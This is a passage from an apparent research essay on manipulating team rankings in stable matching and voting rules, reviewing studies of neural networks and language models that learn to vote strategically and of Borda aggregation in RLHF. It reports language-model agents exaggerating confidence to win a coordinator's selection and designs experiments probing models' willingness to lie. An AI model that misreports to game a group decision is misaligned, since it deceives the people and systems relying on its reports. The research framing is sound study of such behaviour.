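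A member can even get a better match through a lie that makes the team's list worse by that member's own ranking. In the receiving team w1, the sincere team list was m1, m3, m2, which was also r's own ranking, so by Lederer's measure r had nothing to gain. But when r lied and changed the list to m1, m2, m3, the team was matched with r's first choice, m1, instead of r's second, m3.

Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by lying. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can increase the number of pairs of candidates on which the final ranking agrees with the voter. With at least three candidates, this ratio is infinite for every rule that gives points by position, including the Borda rule.

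Suppose six members rank A, B and C in the six possible ways. Each partner gets 6 points, so the alphabetical rule makes the list A, B, C. The member who ranks them C, B, A disagrees with this list on every pair. If that member reports B, C, A, the totals are 7 for B, 6 for A and 5 for C, and the new list, B, A, C, agrees with the member's true ranking on one pair. The ratio is infinite because the member started with zero pairs, although the gain is only one. If all three partners are attainable, the team's match improves from the member's third choice to their second. Lederer notes that with more candidates, a similar lie can gain about half of all the pairs.

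The Minimal Compromise rule, which orders candidates by the worst place any voter gives them, has a finite ratio of m − 2 for m candidates. But a team member can easily exploit it. When T's members vote honestly, A, B and C each have a worst place of third, so they tie and T gets B. Either p or q could get C instead by ranking B last.

### How many honest votes is a lie worth?

The Borda rule looks much better by manipulation leverage, a measure that Berker, Conitzer and colleagues define in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (2026). If a voter stays honest, a rule's manipulation leverage is how many extra voters with the same ballot are enough, in every election, to get a result at least as good for that voter as their best lie would.

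With m candidates, the Borda rule's leverage is m − 2, however many people vote. Suppose a voter lies and makes x win instead of y, whom the voter likes less. The honest ballot already gave x at least one point more than y, and no ballot can give x more than m − 1 points more than y. The lie therefore changes the gap by at most m − 2 points, so no candidate was more than m − 2 points ahead of x under the honest ballot. Each extra copy of that ballot gains x at least one point on every candidate the voter likes less than x. After m − 2 extra copies, none of those candidates is still ahead of x. Berker and colleagues also check that the argument holds when candidates tie.

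The table compares Borda with plurality, which counts only first places, and with instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Here n is the number of voters.

| Rule | Leverage | 5 voters, 20 candidates | 1,001 voters, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 2 | 500 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 4 | 1,000 |

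Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats all voters alike and lets any candidate win can guarantee lower leverage than Borda for electorates of every size. Borda's points show where this limit comes from. If the m candidates are arranged in a circle and a ballot ranks them in that order, it gives each candidate one point more than the next. The differences around the circle must add up to zero, so the last candidate gets m − 1 points less than the first. One ballot can therefore add m − 1 times as much to the point gap between two candidates as another ballot that ranks the same two next to each other.

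Most of the proof shows that something similar holds for every rule with bounded leverage. Near certain closely balanced elections, each ballot has a weight for every pair of neighbours on the circle, and these weights also add up to zero. So in some election a lie is worth at least m − 1 honest ballots, counting the voter's own and m − 2 copies of it.

But each team has only one size, and it is usually small. Berker and colleagues prove that when the number of voters is a multiple of four, either Borda or plurality has the lowest leverage of any rule that gives points by position. Plurality's is lower when there are fewer than about two voters per candidate. In a team of five choosing among twenty professors, a lie is worth at most two extra votes under plurality but up to eighteen under Borda. This seems a good reason for small teams to use plurality, but it assumes that any candidate can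 win.

### When some partners are out of reach

In a proposing team with k possible partners, Borda's leverage is still k − 2 even if only two of those partners are attainable. It can't be higher, because the argument about point gaps also holds for the attainable partners alone.

A team with two members shows that this number can't be lower. Suppose only B and C are attainable. One member ranks C first and B last, which puts C k − 1 points ahead. The other honestly ranks B directly above C, which reduces the lead to k − 2. If the second member instead ranks B first and C last, the two tie, and B wins alphabetically. Each added copy of the second member's honest ballot reduces the lead by only one point, so it would take k − 2 copies to produce the same tie. With twenty partners, eighteen more people would have to join the team.

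The team that chose among E, F, G and H is another worst case. Its fourth member got H by reporting H, G, F, E instead of the true ranking H, E, F, G. If the member had been honest and the team had counted one extra copy of the true ranking, E and H would have tied at 11 points, and E would have won the alphabetical tie-break. With two extra copies, H would have won by 14 points to 13, so the lie was worth two extra honest votes, which is k − 2.

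If members give points only to the partners on the menu, the vote becomes an ordinary Borda election with fewer candidates, so the leverage falls to the size of the menu minus two. Berker and colleagues make the same point about a rule that ignores all but a few fixed candidates. For the team choosing among E, F, G and H, G is unattainable, so the leverage falls from two to one. With two attainable partners, the leverage falls to zero and the vote becomes a majority vote.

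Plurality does far worse when some partners are unattainable. Suppose T orders partners by how many members rank them first. A has two first places, C has one, and B and D have none, so the list is A, C, B, D and T gets C. If r reports B as first choice, A, B and C have one first place each, the list becomes A, B, C, D, and T gets B. However many honest members with r's ranking joined T, it would still get C, because their votes would all count for A, whom T can't get. If a hundred joined, 101 of T's 103 members would prefer B to C.

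This comparison extends to all rules that give points by position. With k places, the k − 1 steps between neighbouring places add up to the full distance between first and last, and unless the steps are all equal, at least one is smaller than average. If only B and C are attainable and a member ranks them on either side of that small step, it can take more than k − 2 honest copies to do as well as a lie. Only the Borda rule makes all the steps equal, so among these rules it has the lowest leverage for a team that doesn't know its menu, however small the team is.

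Successful lies can be common even when leverage is low. Berker and colleagues acknowledge that several studies found Borda manipulable more often than other rules. For a team, how often lies succeed probably matters more than leverage, because leverage compares lying with recruiting like-minded voters, and a student who wants a different professor can't usually bring eighteen such voters into the team.

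Berker and colleagues also consider an election that gives honest voters extra copies of their ballots. Under Borda with m candidates, m − 2 copies each would make honesty the best choice whatever the others did. Under plurality or instant runoff, no number of copies would always be enough, even with only three voters. But a team that could tell which ballots were honest could reject the dishonest ones, so it wouldn't need to reward honesty.

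### Drawing one member's list

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. A team could collect all its members' rankings, draw one member at random and submit that member's ranking as the team list.

If a proposing team drew one member at random and used that member's ranking as its own, no member could gain by lying, whatever the menu is and however the others vote. If the draw picks someone else, the member's ballot has no effect. If it picks the member, deferred acceptance treats their ranking as the team's, so an honest ballot gets them their favourite partner on the menu. In T, drawing p or q leads to C and drawing r leads to B, so T gets C with a probability of two thirds.

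Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with three or more candidates, drawing a voter at random and choosing that voter's favorite is the only strategy-proof lottery that treats voters alike and never picks a candidate when every voter prefers the same alternative. But he thought it left too much to chance.

A draw can also pass over a good compromise. Suppose all four partners are attainable, and three members rank them A, D, B, C; B, D, C, A; and C, D, A, B. The Borda rule gives D 6 points and the others 4 each, so all three members get their second choice. A draw never selects D, because no member ranks D first. Instead, one member gets a first choice, another a third and another a fourth. The members could agree beforehand to put D first, but each would have a reason to break the agreement and list their own favorite first in case the draw picked them.

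This method fails if the team receives proposals. In w1, p's true ranking is m1, m2, m3, and the team gets m1 if that ranking is submitted. q and r both have the true ranking m1, m3, m2, and the team gets m3 if that one is submitted. If everyone is honest, w1 has one chance in three of getting m1, whom all its members like best. If r reports m1, m2, m3 instead, the chance rises to two in three. The lie can't hurt r, because it matters only when the draw picks r, and then the team gets m1 instead of m3.

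The draw settles the conflict between the members, but the member it picks, like a permanent dictator, is in the position of a single receiver, who can gain by lying even without teammates. *Strategy-Proof Approximation Algorithms for the Stable Marriage Problem* (2019) notes that if the other side makes the offers, that side gets the proposers' guarantee that lying can't help them. A clearinghouse could therefore protect w1's members by letting employers propose, but the applicants would lose their protection, and by Roth's theorem no stable procedure protects both sides.

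### Majority votes along a line

A team can avoid relying on chance if its members' preferences follow a certain pattern. Suppose we can place the professors on a line from the most theoretical to the most applied. Members have single-peaked preferences if each likes the professors less and less as we move away from their favourite in either direction. *Compatibility between stability and strategy-proofness with single-peaked preferences on trees* (Mandal, 2023) points out that only 2^(k−1) rankings of k partners fit a given line. That is 8 of the 24 rankings of four partners, and about half a million of the 2.4 quintillion rankings of twenty.

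The team takes a majority vote on every pair of partners and ranks the winner above the loser. If the team has an odd number of members, these votes always produce a complete list, and the team gets the median of its members' favourites on the menu.

The reason is that if the members are lined up by their favourites on the menu, the middle member's favourite, x, beats every other partner in a majority vote. The middle member and everyone to their left have favourites at x or to the left of it, so they all prefer x to any partner further right, and they are a majority. The same argument works in reverse for partners to the left of x. Every set of partners therefore has a winner of this kind, so the votes can't go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

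No member can gain by lying. A member whose favourite on the menu is x already has the best result. A member whose favourite is to the left of x can move the median only by reporting a favourite to the right of x. That can only move the median further right, to someone the member likes less.

The team doesn't need to know its menu. Suppose the partners on the line are A, B, C, D and E, and the three members' favourites are A, C and E. The team gets C if C is attainable. If C is the only unattainable partner and the middle member likes D second best, the members' favourites on the menu are A, D and E, and the team gets D from the same list.

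A team with an even number of members can add one fixed ballot, such as one that ranks the partners from left to right. The same proof then applies, but the extra ballot favours partners on the left.

The main drawback is that the members must agree on the line in advance and reject any ballot that doesn't fit it. T couldn't do this, because no line fits all three of its members. Someone with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one of three partners last, but of A, B and C, p ranks A last, q ranks B last and r ranks C last.

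Without a shared line, majority votes can also be manipulated. If T's members are honest, the votes produce the list A, C, B, D, and T gets C. If r reports B, A, C, D, then B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. If T breaks this circle alphabetically, the list becomes A, B, C, D, and r gets B instead of C.

Single-peaked preferences don't protect a team that keeps the Borda rule. Suppose the partners are ordered A, B, C, D along a line, and the team can only get B or C. Two members rank the partners C, B, A, D, and the third ranks them A, B, C, D. If all three vote honestly, C gets 7 points and B gets 6. If the third member instead reports B, A, C, D, which is also single-peaked, B and C tie at 7, and the team gets B. A majority vote would choose C in both cases.

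On the receiving side, majority votes don't prevent manipulation even when preferences are single-peaked. No member of w1 ranks m1 last, so their rankings are all single-peaked on the line m2, m1, m3. If they are honest, majority votes produce the list m1, m3, m2, and w1 gets m3. If r swaps m2 and m3, p and r outvote q on that pair, the list becomes m1, m2, m3, and w1 gets m1.

Mandal proves that no stable procedure is strategy-proof for both sides when participants may have any single-peaked preferences. Such a procedure can exist only if, on one side, a participant's favourite determines the rest of their ranking. With twenty partners, that would leave only twenty possible rankings.

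### Showing the team its menu

A clearinghouse could also collect everyone else's lists, work out which partners the team can get, and show the members this menu before they vote. The members would then rank only those partners, so a manipulator could no longer use unattainable partners to widen the point gap between attainable ones.

When the menu has two partners, no one can gain by misreporting in a majority vote, and r could not stop T from getting C.

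With three or more partners, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again. The team could draw one member at random, or use the Borda rule on the menu and accept a leverage of the menu's size minus two. But it would also reveal which partners are rivals, which is half of what a manipulator needs to know.

A more basic problem is that each team's menu depends on the other teams' lists. In the market with teams Y and Z, Y's menu contains only A if Z asks B first, but both A and B if Z asks A first. Z's menu depends on Y's list in the same way. If both teams wait to see their menus before voting, neither can vote. The clearinghouse could let one team vote last, but the other would have to vote without knowing its menu.

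No order of voting solves this problem in every market. If each team in turn could see its final menu of partners and choose from it, it would easily see that it should pick its favourite. Economists call a procedure obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a participant has to choose, the worst result that could follow from honesty is at least as good as the best that could follow from a lie. Choosing from a final menu meets this condition because the team gets whichever partner it picks. But *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) proves that when preferences are unrestricted, no procedure that produces a stable matching is obviously strategy-proof for the whole proposing side.

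The problem disappears if all the professors rank the teams in the same order, for example by grades. Deferred acceptance with the teams proposing then gives the same result as serial dictatorship, in which the team with the best grades chooses any professor, the next team chooses from those who remain, and so on. As Gonczarowski and colleagues point out, each participant in serial dictatorship chooses directly from a menu. Each team could therefore wait for its turn and vote only on the professors still available. The first team would still have to choose among all the professors, with no perfect way to vote, but the second-to-last team would have only two left and could choose between them by an honest majority vote.

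## Do trained networks and language models find these manipulations?

The theorems show where an agent could gain by misreporting, but not whether it will find the lie or choose to tell it. For a network that learns from its matches, or a language model that reasons about them, the prediction depends on what the agent reports and how it judges the result:

| What the agent reports | How it judges the match | Proposing team | Receiving team |
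|---|---|---|---|
| The whole team list | By its own true list | No gain | Can gain |
| One member's ballot | By that member's ranking | Can gain, at a teammate's expense | Can gain, with or without a loss to teammates |
| One member's ballot | By the partner's total points if everyone votes honestly | No gain | Can gain |

The last row describes members who share a reward. A member of a proposing team who lies can only get the team a partner whose honest total is the same or lower, so a shared reward should remove the incentive to lie in proposing teams, but not in receiving teams.

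A trained agent may misreport even when it gains nothing by doing so. T's menu is {B, C}, so it gets C with any of the twelve lists, out of 24 possible, that rank C above B. Training in this one market would give an agent no reason to prefer the true list to the other eleven. To learn the right order for every pair of partners, it would need to train in many markets with different menus. An experiment that counts false lists may therefore find a lot of misreporting where nobody gains from it.

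Training an agent on its average results can also favour a lie that sometimes backfires, as long as the lie helps the agent on average.

### Networks that learn to vote dishonestly

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network cast one vote, and everyone else voted honestly. The study covered 26 network sizes and eight voting methods.

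A network received its voter's valuation of each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the election:

- how many first places each candidate had
- the order of the candidates by first places
- which candidate won the majority vote between each pair
- the sizes of those majorities
- the order of those majorities by size
- who would win if everyone voted honestly

The network then gave a probability to every possible ranking, and the researchers took the most probable one as its vote. For training, they used complete information to work out the best ballots and rewarded the network for choosing one of them. They measured profit as how much more the voter valued the new winner than the candidate who would have won had it voted honestly, divided by the difference in value between its favourite and least favourite candidates. A failed lie could make the profit negative. For comparison,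 they calculated the profit of an ideal manipulator who knows every vote and always casts the best ballot.

The Borda rule was highly manipulable even when a network knew only who won each majority vote. In team T, r would learn from this information that p and q both rank C above B, but not by how much. Their two ballots could put C two to six points ahead of B, and r's ballot can make up only three. A network in r's place has to learn when misreporting is worth the risk.

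For most methods, knowing the sizes of the majorities added little. The exceptions were the Borda rule and Black's method, which uses Borda points when no candidate beats all the others. A candidate's Borda points equal the total votes it gets in all its pairwise contests, so a voter who knows the size of every majority can calculate the exact totals. The voter can then subtract their own ballot and work out the best lie.

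Knowing only the voters' first choices was much less useful. With six candidates, it was enough to manipulate plurality but no other method, except perhaps Borda by a very small amount. A team that reveals only its members' first choices would therefore give a trained manipulator little useful information.

Instant runoff resisted manipulation by networks with limited information, although an ideal manipulator could exploit it more than some of the other methods. Minimax and Split Cycle, which both use head-to-head majority votes, also did well. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest victory in every cycle of majority votes and elects whoever is then unbeaten.

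How well these methods resisted manipulation also depended on the voters' preferences, which Holliday and colleagues generated in three ways. In the first, voters valued each candidate independently and at random. In the second, their rankings tended to resemble a common ranking. In both, large enough networks learned to gain by misreporting under all eight methods using only the majority results, though the gains varied greatly. In the third, voters and candidates were points on a plane, and voters preferred candidates close to them. Here even the best networks could not gain under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda points.

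Finding a successful lie under Nanson's method is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks learned to exploit the method for two of the three kinds of preferences. As with coalitions under the Borda rule, this hardness gave small elections little protection. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more from lying, but the networks fell further behind it.

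These results apply most directly to a proposing team that can get any partner. If some partners are unattainable, a manipulator also needs to know which ones, and Holliday and colleagues didn't test this. They also considered only the winner, so we can learn little from their results about receiving teams, where the manipulator has to control who comes second among the proposers.

The training method is another limitation. The networks learned from examples of the best ballots, so their results show that partial information is often enough to recognise a profitable lie. An agent that sees only its own rewards would first have to find such a lie by itself. The method also needs a separate output for every ranking, 720 for six candidates and more than 3.6 million for ten, so the researchers plan to use reinforcement learning for larger elections. They leave open what happens when several voters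 learn to manipulate at once.

### Language models that vote

Some designers already use the Borda rule to combine preferences in systems built from language models. *Lark* (2025) describes a system that generates strategies for several stakeholders and pools their rankings by a Borda count that gives some stakeholders more weight than others. The paper calls this method "robust to strategic manipulation", but neither the theory nor the results from trained networks support that. A stakeholder can still widen the gap between two options in a weighted count by ranking other options between them.

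In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark to test whether a language model would find such a lie. So far they have published the test and some baselines, but no results from language models. They plan to test four unnamed model configurations.

In each election, the model gets its true ranking, the other four voters' ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. A program called the oracle tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 when there are five candidates. A lie is profitable if it elects someone the model truly ranks above the candidate who would win if it voted honestly. The oracle also records the best result any ballot can achieve. The model is scored only on its ballot, not on its explanation.

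This distinguishes several kinds of behaviour. A model may find a profitable lie but miss a better one, or submit a false ballot that gains nothing although a profitable one existed. It may also submit a false ballot when no lie could have helped.

The benchmark has 600 elections with three, four or five candidates, divided equally among plurality, Borda, instant runoff, approval voting and Copeland's method, which counts victories in pairwise majority votes. Half of them contain a profitable lie. Each model will face every election under four instructions:

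- Vote according to your true preferences.
- Cast any valid ballot that gets you the best possible winner.
- Remember that honest voting matters for collective decisions, then vote.
- Act as an expert in computational social choice and find the best ballot.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues predict that models will find more profitable lies when told to act as experts than when simply told to get the best winner, and that reminding them about honesty will reduce pointless lies. They also expect plurality to be easier to exploit than instant runoff. Nobody can check these predictions until the models' answers are available.

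When a profitable lie exists, a random ballot, used here as a baseline, is profitable 22 per cent of the time on average. The rate under plurality is 27 per cent, close to the 26 per cent we would expect if exactly one first choice worked in each election (the average of one in three, one in four and one in five). The rate is highest under instant runoff, at 30 per cent, and lowest under the Borda rule, at 13 per cent.

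A voter who misreports at random does worst under the Borda rule, yet it was one of the easiest rules for Holliday's networks to exploit. The Borda rule uses the whole ballot, so a careless change often has the wrong effect, but a voter who knows which candidate to raise and which to lower has a lot of control over the result.

### Language models that submit a whole list

There are more results for matching. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five proposers and five receivers. Each proposer was a separate language-model agent that received a true ranking and submitted a list. The researchers used five sets of preferences, described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nursery places, and ran each combination 100 times. All agents knew everyone's preferences, which should make profitable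 lies easier to find.

An earlier experiment tested human subjects on two of the sets of preferences, which allows a direct comparison between the models and people. It used deferred acceptance and a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which removes offers that cause someone else's rejection but are later rejected themselves. Removing these offers can give proposers better partners, but the resulting matching may be unstable, and proposers can sometimes gain by lying. Hoshino and colleagues gave their models the same instructions for these two procedures as the human subjects had received.

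| Procedure | Strategy-proof for proposers | Language models telling the truth | Humans telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted variant | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The last row is a looser comparison because the human figures come from experiments with different instructions. In the first two rows, the models were more truthful under deferred acceptance, where lying can't help, than under the variant, where it can. Humans showed the opposite pattern.

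The low human rates extend beyond students in laboratories. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports a school-choice experiment with parents, who usually make these decisions. Parents misreported about as often as students, although students made more obvious mistakes. Both groups often misreported under deferred acceptance, where misreporting never benefited them.

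The models were not always more truthful when the procedure was strategy-proof. Under top trading cycles, each proposer points to its favourite receiver and each receiver to its favourite proposer. When these choices form a loop, every proposer in the loop gets the receiver it points to, and the rest repeat the process. This procedure is strategy-proof for proposers, but Gemini told the truth only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted variant. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles. Humans told the truth 56 to 72 per cent of the time in one earlier experiment and 87 to 96 per cent in another, so the models were not clearly more truthful than humans here.

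The results for the Boston mechanism are better evidence of whether models can find profitable lies than their high truthfulness under deferred acceptance, where a proposer has no profitable lie to find. In the Boston mechanism, receivers accept offers for good as soon as they arrive, so a proposer who first asks someone too popular may find its second choice already taken. The models misreported often, and those that did mostly got the same partner as they would have if everyone had been honest, or a better one. They had more trouble exploiting the efficiency-adjusted variant of deferred acceptance, which is more complicated. Lies there often left the liar with a worse partner, even when the preferences made a profitable lie possible.

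The models may also have remembered the theory instead of working it out. Hoshino and colleagues did not name the procedures or mention dominant strategies in their instructions, but both sometimes came up in the models' reasoning. A model that votes inside a team might remember that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for proposers and conclude that it should vote honestly, even though the theorem covers the team's list and not the model's own ballot.

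Earlier and weaker models made more mistakes. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B act as students applying to four schools by deferred acceptance. They chose these models because the models still made enough errors to study. The models put between 1 and 8 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order, averaging 4.2 per cent. A list of four schools has six pairs, so the average amounts to about one swap of neighbouring schools in every four lists.

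Zhu and colleagues nearly eliminated the errors with a short explanation of why rejection is safe. They told the models that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" and that the list affects when a school considers them, not whether it does, and the average error fell to 0.2 per cent. Describing the procedure as a tree of acceptances and rejections reduced it to 1.7 per cent. But asking the models to plan through the rounds, or to think about what others would do, made their choices worse overall.

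This advice is correct for whoever writes the team's list, but a team member who follows it when voting may give up a better match, as r would in team T.

Truthfulness also varies between models in other strategy-proof procedures. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two models. One model always bid exactly what the item was worth to it. The other did so in only one auction, so by a strict count it was untruthful in 97 per cent of them, but its bids were close to the item's value and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most.

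In the matching experiments, each agent wrote an entire list and judged the result by a single true ranking. The experiments therefore test the first row of the prediction table, and only for proposers, because the receivers' rankings were fixed. The results agree with the theory, but they do not show what happens when an agent controls one ballot among several or when a receiver can lie.

### Finding a lie and telling it

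A model may be able to work out a profitable lie and still not use it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) separates this ability from its use in an experiment with eight language models and 39,569 messages. Each model advised someone whose interests differed somewhat from its own. In the standard theory, such an adviser is deliberately vague: it divides the possible facts into ranges and says only which range the truth falls in.

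Models built for reasoning could calculate the right ranges when told how many to use. The strongest stated them exactly in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, while models without reasoning never did. But the models showed no tendency to use vagueness for their own benefit, and being vague made the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 comparisons. As with deferred acceptance, honesty was also in the models' interest, so the experiment can't show what they would do when lying would benefit them.

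Language models do exaggerate when they have a simple reason to. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of six agents built from Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Each agent proposed a contribution and reported its confidence, and a coordinator selected two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents reported confidence an average of 0.218 higher when selection brought a reward than when the request was neutral. Of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating, 95.8 per cent did.

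The researchers then added a score that penalised inaccurate confidence. Exaggeration fell to 0.07, but 51.6 per cent of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. A small exaggeration incurs only a small penalty under such a score, while crossing the cutoff earns the full reward for selection.

This experiment comes closest of these to lying inside a team, because the agents misreport to influence a group decision. But their lie is much easier to find than r's, because an agent only has to report a higher number, whereas r has to work out which partners T can get and rank the others between B and C. Zhou and colleagues' agents also competed for two places, while a team's members all share one partner.

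### An experiment that joins the vote to the matching

None of these experiments combines a vote inside a team with a matching, and we know of no other that does. Hoshino and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of language models in any matching market.

A joint experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. With four possible partners, a program can try all 24 ballots a member might cast, run deferred acceptance for each, and record whom the team gets. This would give an exact answer key like the voting benchmark's, with the team's match in place of the election winner. Only half the markets should contain a profitable lie, so that the experiment also measures how often models lie when they can't gain from it.

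For a proposing team like T, each model could do the same problem in four forms:

1. It writes the whole team list and takes the sincere team list as its true preference. It should find no profitable lie, because none exists.
2. It votes as r and sees the other members' ballots and all the lists in the market. A profitable lie exists.
3. It votes as r with the same information and also sees T's menu.
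4. It votes as r in an election with no market, in which only B and C can win. The ballots that succeed are the same as in the second and third forms.

Comparing the last three would show where a model fails. If it succeeds in the election and with the menu but not in the second form, it probably couldn't work out which partners T can get. If it succeeds in the election but votes honestly even when it sees the menu, the mention of deferred acceptance may have made it apply the theorem to the wrong list. If it also fails in the election, it has trouble with the Borda rule itself or is unwilling to lie.

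The researchers could vary the request to test whether a model is unable to manipulate or just unwilling. They could ask it to vote on r's behalf, to get r the best possible partner, or only to say which ballot would get r that partner, without casting it. If a model names the successful ballot under the third request but votes honestly under the first, it can find the manipulation but doesn't use it.

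The receiving side must be tested in separate markets, because the same habits don't work there. In the version of w1 whose members all agree, putting the target first and the strongest rival last gives the ballot m1, m2, m3, which fails. Only m2, m1, m3 succeeds. A model that finds this ballot has probably followed the chain of rejections, though a random choice would pick it one time in six. The original w1 is a weaker test, because any ballot that puts m2 above m3 works, so a random ballot succeeds half the time. In T, a random ballot succeeds one time in four.

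Networks trained by reinforcement learning could test the predictions about rewards. In one group, each member's reward would depend on how that member ranks the team's partner. In another, all members of a team would share a reward based on the partner's total points on honest ballots. After training in many random markets, members with individual rewards should gain by lying whether their team makes or receives proposals, while members with a shared reward should gain only when their team receives them. The comparison should use the matches they get rather than the number of false ballots, since many false ballots have no effect.

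Finally, all the members could be learning agents or copies of one language model. If all three members of T know the menu and exaggerate, T gets C, just as it does when everyone votes honestly. Researchers would need to save the ballots as well as the match, because the match alone wouldn't show that all three had lied.

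## Does training on human preferences already use the Borda rule?

Under simplifying assumptions, training on human preferences already uses the Borda rule. The agents in the experiments above voted when the decision was made, but many language models already depend on votes cast earlier, during training. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called labellers see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developers then use these choices to train the model.

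The developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. The usual fit assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer with score u(a) beats one with score u(b) with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer with a one-point lead has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one with a two-point lead about 88 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the labellers' choices most likely. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

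The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one set of scores underlies all the choices. But labellers disagree, and the reward model is not given information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted model then ranks the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count here is the probability that a random labeller prefers it to a random option, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

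This Borda count gives the same order as Borda points, since an option's points equal its total votes across all the pairs.

The main equation in the proof appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Consider one option's score while the others stay fixed. A higher score makes the option's wins more likely under the model and its losses less likely. At the best fit these effects balance, which happens when the model predicts exactly as many wins for the option as it actually has. If p(a, c) is the share of labellers who prefer a to c, and σ turns a lead in score into a probability of winning, then for every option a

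sum over c of σ(u(a) − u(c)) = sum over c of p(a, c).

If we count the comparison of a with itself as half a win on each side, all options face the same opponents. The left side then depends on a only through a's score, and rises with it, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

An option that loses every comparison, as D does in team T, has no best score, because a lower one always fits better. Siththaranjan and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty for scores far from zero. The penalty adds a term to the left side that rises with the score, so the order stays the same.

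Their paper also contains an example in which the fit goes against a majority. In a version with 100 labellers and three answers, the Borda points are:

| Labellers | Ranking | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | a, b, c | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 | b, c, a | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | c, b, a | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 120 | 130 | 50 |

Sixty labellers rank a first, but the fitted model gives b the highest score. Solving the equations gives these predictions:

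| Comparison | Labellers | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 60% | 46% |
| a beats c | 60% | 74% |
| b beats c | 90% | 76% |

No set of scores can match all three of the labellers' percentages. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so if a beat b 60 per cent of the time and b beat c 90 per cent of the time, a would have to beat c about 93 per cent of the time. The fit instead matches each answer's total. For example, a's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns, but the model is wrong about which of a and b most people prefer.

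Answer b isn't the best on average either. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, the sixty like answer a very much, and its average value to the labellers is 6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c.

### How much of this survives in practice?

The theorem depends on how developers process the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. The fitted model then ranks options as Copeland's method does, by how many of these votes each option wins. In the example, this puts a first.

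The result also depends on which pairs the labellers see. If c makes up less than a quarter of the options in the comparisons, instead of a third, a overtakes b, even though no labeller's preferences have changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens even with unlimited data. It also extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In its analysis of a Pew survey question about electric cars, a modest change in how often each of the four possible responses appeared changed the winner.

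Near-copies have a similar effect. If two slightly reworded copies of a are added, c makes up only a fifth of the options, and a moves ahead of b. Halpern and colleagues expect this to be common, since a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

A real reward model can't score each option independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every labeller prefers the second. The Borda rule never does this, so the theorem describes the target of the fit, which a trained network may not reach.

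*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labellers' answers often reflect no stable preference. Any voting rule, including Borda, then has few stable preferences to aggregate.

Researchers have also used the Borda result to study how much utility people lose on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the best possible average utility with what a method achieves in the worst case. Their bounds depend on β, which is larger when people's choices follow their utilities more reliably. For large β, every method that sees one comparison per person can fall short by a factor of about β/2. Nash learning, which can answer with a lottery over several options, does no worse than this. The Borda fit can fall short by a factor of at least about β, and with the penalty for moving away from the original model, the loss can grow exponentially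 in β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, defend RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner" in an analysis that limits how large the rewards can get.

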